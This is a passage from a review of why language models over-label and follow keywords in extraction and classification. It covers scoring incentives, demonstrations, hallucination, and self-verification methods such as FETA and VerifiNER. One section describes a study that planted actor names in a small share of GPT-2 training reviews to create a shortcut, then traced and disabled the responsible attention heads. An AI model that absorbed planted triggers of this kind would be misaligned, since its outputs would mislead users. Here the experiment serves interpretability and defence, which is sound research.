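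Wang and Song found that a written definition can have a strong effect when it leaves out a group. They gave the models HateCheck's definition, which doesn't list immigrants as a protected group. Hy4 then missed 13 hostile sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught, and the reason given in its output was that immigrants were not on the list. The definition does list sex, but it did not improve detection of hostility towards women by a statistically significant amount. Hy4 seems to have followed the definition for immigrants but not for women.

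Some apparent errors come from different definitions of hate speech. All four models flagged "You are human garbage", which HateCheck counts as harmless because it doesn't attack a protected group. Of the 26 sentences that all four models got wrong, 24 were of this general kind. Under a policy against personal abuse, most of those answers would be correct.

Policy can't easily explain the results for "you", because Yue and Vance gave Haiku the same question and definitions as the human raters. Disagreement among raters is a more serious objection, since a comment can count as harmless even if nearly half of them called it toxic. But when the researchers kept only comments that no rater had marked as toxic or offensive in any way, Haiku's false-positive rate still rose with the number of such words, from 8.3% to 42.9%.

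Models' explanations are weaker evidence than these word swaps. When Wang, Yu and colleagues asked GPT models to explain their false positives, the answers were vague and followed a template. Chance and Chang found that adding definitions to the prompt filled the models' explanations for both labels with words from those definitions. Llama 3 once labelled a sentence as ableist but wrote that the sentence had nothing to do with autism. LLaVA correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but justified the label with a phrase that did not appear in the meme.

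## Why do models over-label and follow keywords?

Alansari and Luqman trace hallucination to six stages of a model's development, from collecting training data to producing an answer. The most useful evidence on over-labelling and keyword overfocus concerns how developers score models, how users write prompts, what models retain from training, and how a network processes a prominent word.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

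Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. Developers choose and tune models by their test scores, which favours models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper surveys score answers only as right or wrong.

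A penalty for wrong answers changes the arithmetic. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows what happens to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score | Better choice |
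|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, has the correct figure and adds a real example of the problem. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

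Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination results from training and incentives and is not an inherent deficiency of language models. This contradicts the 2023 description of it as an "intrinsic pitfall". They show that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors even if the training data contain none.

The proof turns a text generator into a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this classifier often confuses valid statements with errors, the model must also generate errors, at a rate at least about twice the classifier's. The classifier does worst on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

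This explanation fits invented medical codes well because the code for a diagnosis is arbitrary, like a person's birthday. It explains less about over-labelling, where the sentence usually contains all the information needed to label it correctly.

### Does the guessing argument apply to extraction?

A model that answers "I don't know" to a factual question never earns the point, but in extraction, a model that answers "no relation" for a pair of unrelated entities is correct. A test that measures accuracy and contains many of these null instances therefore rewards caution. Guessing a label is always better than answering "none" only when the test has no null instances, as in the version of SciERC that kept only related pairs.

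Extraction researchers mostly use F1, which falls between these cases. It gives no credit for correctly leaving a null instance alone, but a false positive lowers precision. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out how sure a system should be before it returns an item. F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2TP / (items returned + gold items)

Returning one more item adds 1 to the denominator of F1, and adds 2 to the numerator if the item is right. The extra item therefore raises F1, on average, if its probability of being right is more than half the current F1. A system whose best possible F1 is 60% should return any item with at least a 30% chance of being right, and one whose best possible F1 is 20% should return any item with at least a 10% chance. The threshold never exceeds 50%, and worse systems gain more by over-labelling.

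In the extreme case, a program that can't tell related pairs from unrelated ones gets a higher F1 by marking every pair as related than by guessing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are related. If the program marks 100 pairs at random, about 10 will be right and its F1 will be about 10%. If it marks all 1,000, its F1 rises to 18%. Lipton and colleagues call marking everything undesirable when true cases are rare, as they usually are in extraction.

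F1 therefore rewards a weak system for over-labelling, but this doesn't show that developers trained language models to do so. None of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 survey tests extraction, so the habit would have to carry over from other tasks. There is some evidence that it can. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards for a model's answers often makes the model's confidence less accurate and increases its wrong answers in other subjects. Such training can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3 was already over-labelling in 2023, before reinforcement learning for reasoning became common.

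Many false positives also don't look like guesses. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested whether models can tell if one thing directly causes another. When a model asserted a link that did not exist and gave a readable confidence score, the score was between 80 and 100 in 78% to 85% of cases, depending on the type of pair. A model guessing to gain points should have been less sure, although its stated confidence may not match the probability it gives its answer.

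### Offering a way out matters more than the penalty

If models took the penalty for errors into account, stating a higher penalty in the prompt should make them more cautious. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts contained factual questions and a scoring rule under which the model should abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold.

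With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold barely affected whether the models abstained.

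Larger models respond somewhat better. According to Moon, the four leading models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a program that always abstains. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalty grew, even when prompted to use their confidence to avoid it.

This is evidence against the idea that models work out the best strategy for each test. It doesn't refute the guessing argument, which is about how scores shape a model during training, because a habit learned that way could persist whatever the prompt says.

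Models also don't always prefer to guess. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers let GPT-4o, a 2024 model, abstain without setting a confidence threshold for answering. It abstained more often when it was less confident, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%, which is more cautious than right-or-wrong scoring would justify.

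For extraction, these results suggest that a visible "none" option may help more than a warning about errors. GPT-5.5's results on forms with and without such an option are consistent with this. But the option isn't always enough; Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, had one on SciERC and seldom used it.

### Demonstrations that encourage more output

A prompt's wording or demonstrations can also imply that there is something to find. If every demonstration contains a relation, a model that imitates them will produce a relation each time.

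*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) shows that demonstrations can strongly affect how much a model outputs. The researchers asked SmolLM2, a small open model, to extract relations from aviation safety reports. The gold annotation contained 467 relations.

| Prompt | Relations returned | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 129 | 0 | 0% |
| One demonstration | 281 | 26 | 9.3% |
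| Several fixed demonstrations | 743 | 31 | 4.2% |
| Prompt with retrieved material | 651 | 25 | 3.8% |

With several demonstrations instead of one, the model produced 462 more relations but only five more correct ones. It may have learned from the examples to write long lists. The false positives include malformed relations as well as invented ones, so the table doesn't measure over-labelling alone. The F1 scores, 6.95% with one demonstration and 5.12% with several, are also close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

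In the study of causal links, prompts whose demonstrations included written-out reasoning produced the highest rate of confident false positives. Models made these errors on 32.3% of indirect pairs and 30.4% of pairs with cause and effect reversed, compared with 22.1% of other unlinked pairs. Rain and accidents are an indirect pair, for example, because rain makes roads wet and wet roads cause accidents, so the right answer to a question about a direct link is "no". Demonstrations that reason step by step may encourage a model to find a connection whenever one can be argued for.

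A model may also favour a label because many demonstrations have it, or because the last one does. This bias could increase or reduce over-labelling, since a prompt full of "no relation" examples should make a model more cautious. A direct test would vary only the share of null instances among the demonstrations, which neither the aviation study nor the causal one did. Qwen hallucinated less with a longer prompt, but that prompt changed several things at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the share of null instances alone.

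### Remembered facts and everyday meanings

A model can fill a gap in the text from memory. *Kastor* (2025), a study of small language models fine-tuned to extract facts, has two categories for such errors. In a "factual hallucination", the model gives a value of the right type that the text neither states nor implies, such as a year of birth for someone whose birth the text doesn't mention. In an "abusive completion", the text supports part of the value and the model adds the rest, such as the day and month when the text supports only the year.

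These categories describe the output, not its cause. When a model gives a birth date that isn't in the text, a correct date probably came from the training data, but a wrong one shows only that the model supplied something of the expected type.

Name swaps are better evidence that memory can override a text. In the Bill Gates example, hiding the names was enough to change GPT-3.5's answer from "founder" to "visitor", so the model's associations with those names must have produced the first answer. The names planted in the *Harmful Factuality* tests also support this, since a model could restore "Einstein" only by drawing on something outside the altered text.

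A model learns the everyday meanings of words such as "location" or "member of" from general text, but a dataset's annotation rules may define them more narrowly. This mismatch could explain some of GPT-3's errors with relations that were real but not on the list. If so, a clearer prompt might help. The mismatch can't explain cases such as "silver medal" labelled as a location, which no reasonable definition would allow.

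### Attention heads that act on a name

The experiments so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs, but Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, looked for the parts of a network that turn a keyword into a label. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They planted actors' names in about 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (0.3%), with one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

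This was enough to make the model rely heavily on the actors' names as a shortcut. Its accuracy averaged 77% on test reviews with their original names, but 44% when a positive review contained the "negative" actor or the reverse. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model got every mismatched review wrong.

GPT-2 processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one word's position to another, and a component called an MLP transforms the information at each position. To find out which components carried the name's effect, Eshuijs and colleagues used a method called path patching:

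1. They ran the model on a positive review that contained the "negative" actor.
2. They ran it again with a random name of the same length and gender, and stored the output of every component.
3. They repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with the stored version from the second.
4. They measured how far the balance between the two labels changed.

Head 2 in layer 11 had the largest effect, followed by heads 10 and 6 in layer 10. Head 2 in layer 11 also attended more to the planted names than to random ones. The MLPs in earlier layers, especially the first layer, seem to attach information to the name, and these heads then copy that information to the position where the model produces its label.

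As a check, the researchers transferred only this path from a run with the "negative" actor to a run with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the actor's name was present. The path therefore accounts for a little over half of the effect on positive reviews and 69% of the effect on negative ones.

They then switched off the heads that pushed most strongly towards a label:

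| Test reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive, "negative" actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative, original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative, "positive" actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average loss from a mismatched name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the heads cause much of the keyword overfocus in this model and are not essential for judging the rest of the review.

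Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model decides before it has processed the whole text. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so in the review "Excitedly I begin watching the movie starring Morgan Freeman but I dozed off ...", the information stored at the actor's name can't depend on the words after it. The name can therefore push the model towards a label regardless of the second half. But the attention heads copy this information to the end of the prompt, where the model can also use the rest of the review. It may be more accurate to say that an early partial judgement outweighs later evidence.

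The researchers tested one small model and one kind of planted shortcut, and they warn that later heads can sometimes compensate for those switched off. They also traced the heads' effects back to individual words in reviews without planted names and found ratings such as "4/10", a shortcut already known to occur in these reviews. It is not known whether a large model given only a prompt uses similar heads.

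### The car wash question

A prominent detail can also mislead a model outside labelling. In February 2026, social media users shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The task differs from labelling because the model gives advice and the need for the car is not stated in the question. The example is still useful here because researchers can precisely vary the strength of the misleading detail.

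Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, first released in March and since revised, did this with seven open models from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated a score from the model's probabilities:

*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. The comparison case is a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance.

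No model behaved that way. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to 1). For every model, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee shop curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount, which ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. The hidden constraint therefore shifted the answer towards driving but didn't decide it. The six models switched to "drive" only at longer distances, from 200 metres to 3 kilometres depending on the model.

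GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, correctly preferring driving in all six wordings. But its curve also followed the distance, so it did not treat the constraint as decisive. Its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, so a shift of 2.5 was enough to make it choose driving.

Li and colleagues therefore also tested ten models on 100 pairs of questions in which changing a word or two removes the constraint. In one pair, the first question involves moving a couch and the second a lamp. The models acted as if the constraint still applied in 12% to 39% of answers, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the constraint applied but wrong in 18% of answers when it didn't. A test with only questions where the constraint applies would miss these errors, just as an extraction test without null instances misses over-labelling.

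A model may fail to use a constraint even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 tasks that were impossible as described but full of numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but still went along with the request in 44.0% of cases. When the researchers asked about the same facts without the task, models often answered correctly. These rates don't measure how common the failure is in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that had already exposed this failure.

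The car wash results are a reasonable model of keyword overfocus, in which a strong cue outweighs the rest of the text but the model still responds to that text. They don't directly show which part of the network is responsible, and giving advice that depends on an unstated constraint may be harder than reading a stated relation.

### Are the two failures one?

A keyword can directly cause over-labelling. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* describes a false COMPARE relation between two tasks joined by "instead of". The researchers trace the error to a demonstration in the prompt that linked "POS tagging" (marking parts of speech) and "named entity recognition" with COMPARE, and they blame the two names appearing together again in the test sentence.

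If they are right, the answer is both a hallucination and a case of keyword overfocus. But the words "instead of" also contrast the two tasks, so the model may have misread an ambiguous phrase. Replacing only the task names would distinguish these explanations. The LUKE example with "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter" is clearer, because changing only the names turned a correct "no relation" into "members".

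*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied this connection in question answering. The researchers created profiles of 20,000 imaginary people and linked surnames to facts such as a birthplace. A setting called ρ controlled how strong the link was. At ρ = 0.9, the surname determined the fact 90% of the time and the fact was random otherwise. The researchers trained small models on some of the profiles, then asked the models about people who were not in the training data.

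As ρ increased, the models became more likely to invent an answer that fitted the surname. Methods that detect hallucinations from a model's confidence or internal activity became less reliable. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

The researchers then tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models on SimpleQA. They measured the association between the names in a question and those in the model's answer by how often both appeared in the same Wikipedia articles:

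association = articles with both / articles with either

Answers with stronger associations were more consistent across ten attempts, and the models gave them higher confidence scores. In the two smaller models, where the researchers could test a full range of detectors, most detectors did little better than chance on the group with the strongest associations. Shared articles are a loose measure of a false association, since names that often appear together are often truly related. The experiment with invented people is better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled the link.

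This is one possible explanation for the confident false positives in the study of causal links. If a familiar combination of words leads a model to assign a high probability to a false relation, penalizing low-confidence answers would not prevent the error. Applying this explanation to extraction is an inference, because Wang, Dong and colleagues tested models on recalling facts rather than extracting them from text.

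Over-labeling and keyword-following can also occur separately. GPT-5.5 filled in a field about replies it had never seen, probably because the form required an answer and not because of a keyword. Unfamiliar names made the relation-extraction model SuRE answer "no relation" too often, so its dependence on names caused omissions. The closest thing to a count of the overlap comes from Liu, Nishida and colleagues, who sorted apparent false positives in biomedical passages and attributed only about one in ten to a prominent word.

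## Does asking the model to check its own answers help?

Self-verification, in which a second prompt asks the model whether its answer is correct, raised F1 by less than a point in most of the 2023 NER tests. Later results vary widely and seem to depend on what the second prompt asks and whether it gives the model new information.

### The Hendrix example

After GPT-3 marked "Hendrix" as a location in "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17", Wang and colleagues checked the answer in three steps:

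1. A program puts the sentence into a new prompt and asks whether the word "Hendrix" in it is a location entity, to be answered with yes or no.
2. The prompt also contains solved examples of the same kind of question. In one, the answer for "Britain" is yes. In another, the answer for "British" in "British mutton" is no. A fine-tuned encoder model picks these examples from the training data by finding words similar to the one in question.
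3. If GPT-3 answers "no", the program deletes the mark.

The first prompt in this example was poor because it gave GPT-3 no example of a sentence with nothing to mark. Its only demonstration was "Columbus is a city", with "Columbus" marked as a location. The second prompt did include a "no" example, so if GPT-3 does better on it, the reason may be the demonstrations rather than the checking. A fairer test would first add a demonstration with nothing to mark to the original prompt.

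Using only null instances doesn't work either. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 two demonstrations that contained no organisations, it returned "Japan [Organization Entity] get lucky win", which is not in the required format.

### Gains in the 2023 studies

The table shows F1 for GPT-3 (davinci-003) on four full test sets, using the best method of choosing demonstrations for the first prompt.

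| Dataset | No check | Check without demonstrations | Check with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 | 89.97% | 90.62% | 90.91% |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | 81.73% | 82.08% | 82.20% |
| ACE2004 | 73.62% | 74.16% | 74.20% |
| ACE2005 | 72.96% | 73.46% | 73.59% |

The full check added 0.5 to 0.9 points. It added somewhat more when the first prompt used a weaker method of choosing demonstrations, for example 1.8 points on ACE2004.

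With self-checking, precision on CoNLL 2003 rose from 88.5% to 89.8%, as expected, but recall also rose, from 91.4% to 92.1%. A step that only removes answers cannot find new names, so the rise in recall needs another explanation. GPT-3 received a separate prompt for each entity type, so it may have sometimes given the same word two types, and deleting the wrong one could have let the right one count.

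Sun and colleagues added their techniques to ChatGPT one at a time, which makes it possible to see what each contributed on CoNLL 2003:

| Technique added | F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations (starting point) | 68.4% | |
| Demonstrations with a similar general meaning | 80.2% | +11.8 |
| Demonstrations chosen with a fine-tuned encoder | 84.8% | +4.6 |
| Several prompts and a vote | 88.2% | +3.4 |
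| Written-out reasoning | 88.4% | +0.2 |
| Self-verification | 88.9% | +0.5 |

Self-verification accounted for 0.5 points of the 20.5-point gain, while better-chosen demonstrations accounted for 16.4. On OntoNotes 5.0, self-verification accounted for 0.3 of 23.6 points. It was added last, when fewer errors remained, so these figures may understate its value. But even with random demonstrations, Wang and colleagues found that it added only 0.8 points on CoNLL 2003.

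The gains on other tasks were also small. The largest clear gain was 1.5 points, on a question-answering dataset, and accuracy in identifying word senses fell by 0.1 points. For RTE, an inference dataset, the paper's text reports both no change and a gain of 6.4 points. The larger figure can't be right, since the table lists accuracy as 92.9% before the check and 93.1% after all the techniques.

Relation extraction would be the most useful test because it has so many null instances. Sun and colleagues call the gain on this task significant, but the paper prints its event-extraction table a second time in place of the relation-extraction results.

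### When deleting answers raises F1

A check that only deletes can remove false positives, but it also risks removing correct answers. As before, F1 is 2*T*/(*n* + *g*) for a model that proposes *n* items, of which *T* are correct, when there are *g* gold items. If the check deletes *d* items, of which *c* were correct, the new score is:

F1 after the check = 2(*T* − *c*) / (*n* + *g* − *d*)

The second score is higher than the first only if:

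*c*/*d* < *T* / (*n* + *g*) = F1/2

Deleting items raises F1 only if the share of deletions that were mistakes is less than half the original F1. This is the counterpart of Lipton and colleagues' rule for returning an extra item.

Suppose a model proposes 100 items, 80 of them correct, and there are 100 gold items. Its F1 is 0.80, and deleting items after a self-check lowers that score only if more than 40% of the deleted items were correct.

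| Deleted | Share of deletions that were correct items | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.800 |
| 10 wrong items and 4 correct ones | 29% | 0.817 |
| 10 wrong items and 8 correct ones | 44% | 0.791 |

In both cases the check found half of the 20 errors. The difference is four more correct items lost.

A check that only deletes also cannot recover the 20 gold items the model missed. Even if it removed every wrong item and no correct ones, F1 would reach only 0.889.

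A check that deleted items at random would lower F1. The share of correct items among its deletions would equal the model's precision, *P*, which is always above the rule's limit of *P* × *R*/(*P* + *R*), where *R* is recall. When precision and recall are equal, the limit is half the precision, so a check raises F1 only if the items it deletes are correct less than half as often as the model's answers in general.

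When recall is far higher than precision, a much weaker check is enough to raise F1. In the hydropower study, Llama 3B had 21% precision and 95% recall with the simplest prompt. At those levels, deleting values raises F1 if fewer than 17% of the deleted values are correct. With random deletion, 21% would be correct, so a check only slightly better than chance would have raised F1.

F1 is not always the right goal, however. Someone compiling a list of drug side effects for automatic use might accept a lower F1 to get fewer false entries.

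### Results with later models

Wang (2026), in *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets*, tried the yes-or-no check with Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, on 214 tweets that were difficult for an encoder model. Each checking prompt contained the tweet and a definition of the entity type.

With the check, precision rose, recall fell from 71.7% to 70.2%, and F1 changed by only 0.03 points. The drop in recall means the check removed about 6 of the 390 correct names in these tweets. For F1 to stay at about 68%, it must also have removed about 12 wrong names. About one deletion in three was therefore a mistake, which is almost exactly the rate above which deletions lower F1 (half the F1, or about 34%).

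As in 2023, demonstrations mattered far more than self-checking. When both prompts included definitions, going from no demonstrations to 40 similar ones raised F1 from 58.2% to 67.7%.

The check worked better on car advertisements. *AutoSpecNER* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments the check raised the F1 of Mistral-7B from 37.5% to 40.9% and that of LLaMA3-8B from 47.3% to 48.1%, mainly through higher precision. Some rare types gained much more, such as battery capacity, where LLaMA3-8B's F1 rose from 29.1% to 55.2%. The researchers ran a separate prompt for every type on every advertisement, so most prompts about a rare type involved an advertisement that didn't mention it. Over-labelling should be most common in those cases, and a check most useful.

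Takahashi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn from Their Mistakes?*, let the model revise its answers instead of only deleting them. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, to correct its own NER output without any further training or outside information:

| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (biomedical) | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| OntoNotes 5.0 (general) | 53.1% | 55.1% |
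| WNUT 2017 (rare and new names) | 54.9% | 52.6% |
| SciER (scientific papers) | 56.0% | 55.8% |

The average barely changed. Revision can in principle recover missed names, but here it did about as much harm as good.

### Why models abandon correct answers

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied this problem with 3,270 yes-or-no factual questions. After every answer, right or wrong, they wrote "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The last column below is derived from the other three.

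| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers made right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 68% |

Every model in the table changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so a changed answer was some evidence that the first was wrong. Accuracy still fell because the models had far more right answers to change. GPT-4o corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.5%.

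Asking "Are you sure?" may be part of the cause. The researchers estimated how strongly Llama 3 8B favoured the correct answer after each layer, and found that this question had nearly the same effect as "You are wrong." The model apparently treated a neutral question as a sign of a mistake. Llama models also switched their leading answer between layers more often during the second attempt (14.1%, compared with 8.3% during the first).

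In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the conversation and measured how the probability of the final answer changed. When a model abandoned a correct answer, the request to reconsider usually influenced the final answer more than the original question did. To counter this, they suggest repeating the question after the request, or fine-tuning on fewer than ten examples.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, is zero. But accuracy still fell when Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of zero and wording meant to be fair.

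These results don't carry over directly to extraction. An extraction prompt includes the text needed to check the answer, and a question such as "Is Hendrix a location?" can be asked without telling the model that the answer was its own. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier. But greater size alone may not solve the problem. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at verifying their own answers on reasoning tasks.

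### Asking for a type instead of a yes or no

FETA, short for "First Extract, Tag Afterwards", replaces the yes-or-no question with a new labelling task. Shlyk, Montanelli and colleagues designed it for medical texts, where models often confuse related entity types (*Mind Your Steps in Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, 2026).

In their example, the task is to find chemicals and drugs. The first prompt, which includes annotation guidelines written by experts, returns "lysophosphatidic acid", "LPA1" and "LPA3". The second prompt contains the original text, this list, and an instruction to mark every listed item in the text with its type. The model can label LPA1 and LPA3 as proteins, and a program then discards them because the task covers only chemicals and drugs. The second prompt contains no hint that an answer is wrong, and it lets the model give real but irrelevant items a type of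 their own.

The researchers measured the effect of this second step without the guidelines. The table shows the change in F1, in percentage points, on sets of texts about diseases, chemicals and genes. All four models date from 2024.

| Model | Diseases (BC5CDR) | Chemicals (NLM-Chem) | Genes (NLM-Gene) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +5.4 | +8.6 | +8.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | +2.7 | +2.4 | +2.5 |
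| Gemma 2 9B | +1.2 | +3.9 | +1.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +0.8 | +3.8 | +1.9 |

The average gain was 3.5 points, several times what the yes-or-no check added in 2023. The guidelines alone added 1.8 points, and the two together added 5.3. GPT-4o mini gained most from the second step, probably because its first answers had the lowest precision, which left more wrong items to remove.

Asking for names and types in separate steps seems to help. With GPT-4o mini on the chemistry texts, F1 was 58.9% when a single prompt asked for both, 65.4% when it asked only for a list of names, and 76.0% with the complete FETA method. But Shlyk and colleagues did not run a yes-or-no check on the same first answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the form of the question.

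FETA's second step can discard candidates but can't add any. *SMADE-IE* (2026) describes a checking prompt that tells the model to reject candidates with the wrong type and add any missing entities. This allows recall to rise above that of the first step, but a model that over-labels may also add more wrong entities. An added entity raises F1 only if its probability of being correct is more than half the current F1.

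### Checking against a knowledge base

A model may repeat its mistake in the second prompt if it lacks the knowledge to correct it. VerifiNER, by Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *VerifiNER*, therefore looks up each answer in UMLS, a database of medical terms with definitions and categories. It has three stages:

1. A program generates shorter and longer versions of the proposed name from the surrounding words and discards those that it can't find in the database.
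2. GPT-3.5 reads the database entry for each remaining version and assigns it a type.
3. GPT-3.5 chooses the version that best fits the sentence. It does this several times, and the most common choice wins.

For example, an extraction system had labelled "bupivacaine arrhythmogenicity" as a disease. The full phrase was not in the database, but "bupivacaine" (an anaesthetic) and "arrhythmogenicity" were. GPT-3.5 chose the gold annotation, "bupivacaine" as a chemical, in nine out of ten attempts.

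Kim and colleagues applied VerifiNER to three extraction systems and compared it with a prompt that simply asked GPT-3.5 to revise the answers. The table shows the F1 scores.

| System and dataset | Original | Simple revision | VerifiNER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NER, GENIA | 48.3% | 49.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-NER, BC5CDR | 59.6% | 56.5% | 61.9% |
| ConNER, GENIA | 83.9% | 73.4% | 85.0% |
| ConNER, BC5CDR | 90.3% | 86.3% | 93.2% |
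| BioBERT, GENIA | 59.4% | 58.2% | 72.3% |
| BioBERT, BC5CDR | 87.2% | 68.2% | 92.6% |

Simple revision lowered F1 in five of the six cases, by as much as 19 points, while VerifiNER raised it in all six. VerifiNER increased precision by an average of 13 points over the original systems and reduced recall by less than 2 points. When GPT-3.5 had to rely on its own knowledge instead of the database, F1 for GPT-NER on GENIA fell to 38.4%, about 10 points below the score with no check.

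The database was unusually helpful, which weakens this evidence for outside information. When a candidate was missing from UMLS, the researchers added it to the database if human annotators had marked it as an entity in the datasets. The final version covered more than 90% of the gold entities. The researchers argue that this is fair because the model still had to choose between several candidates. But the additions also made a name's absence from the database strong evidence that the name was wrong, which would be less true of new drugs or newly named genes in ordinary use.

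Shlyk and colleagues compare FETA with both earlier methods on BC5CDR:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NER | 79.8% | 47.5% | 59.5% |
| VerifiNER | 91.0% | 46.9% | 61.9% |
| FETA | 76.8% | 81.9% | 79.2% |

The F1 scores aren't a fair comparison of the checks, although FETA's is by far the highest. The scores for the other two methods are identical to those Kim and colleagues published for GPT-3.5 in 2024. FETA's advantage is entirely in recall, which depends mainly on how many names the first prompt finds. VerifiNER started from a list that contained fewer than half of the gold names, and its precision is 14 points higher than FETA's.

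### Training a model to correct itself

Since prompting alone did not help GPT-4o-mini much, Takahashi and colleagues trained smaller open models to find and fix their own errors. They first looked at what models get wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. On OntoNotes 5.0, between 70% and 78% of the wrong answers overlapped with a real name but had the wrong boundaries, the wrong type or both.

Correcting a wrong answer raises F1 more than deleting it does. In the example with 100 proposed items, 80 of them correct, deleting one wrong item raises F1 by 0.4 points, while replacing it with the right answer raises F1 by 1 point.

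To create training examples, the researchers divided each dataset into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and had it label the remaining part. They compared its output with the gold annotation to collect real mistakes, each with a category and a correction, without any new human work. The final model learned to extract names, classify errors and correct them. During testing, it could repeat the last two steps up to eight times.

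The table gives average F1 on eight datasets. In the last column, the gold annotations determine whether each answer is correct, so the model only has to correct the wrong ones.

| Model | Trained to extract | Also trained to correct | With correction during testing | With perfect error detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 73.5% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75.6% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 86.9% |
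| OLMo-2 7B | 76.8% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.4% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 87.7% |

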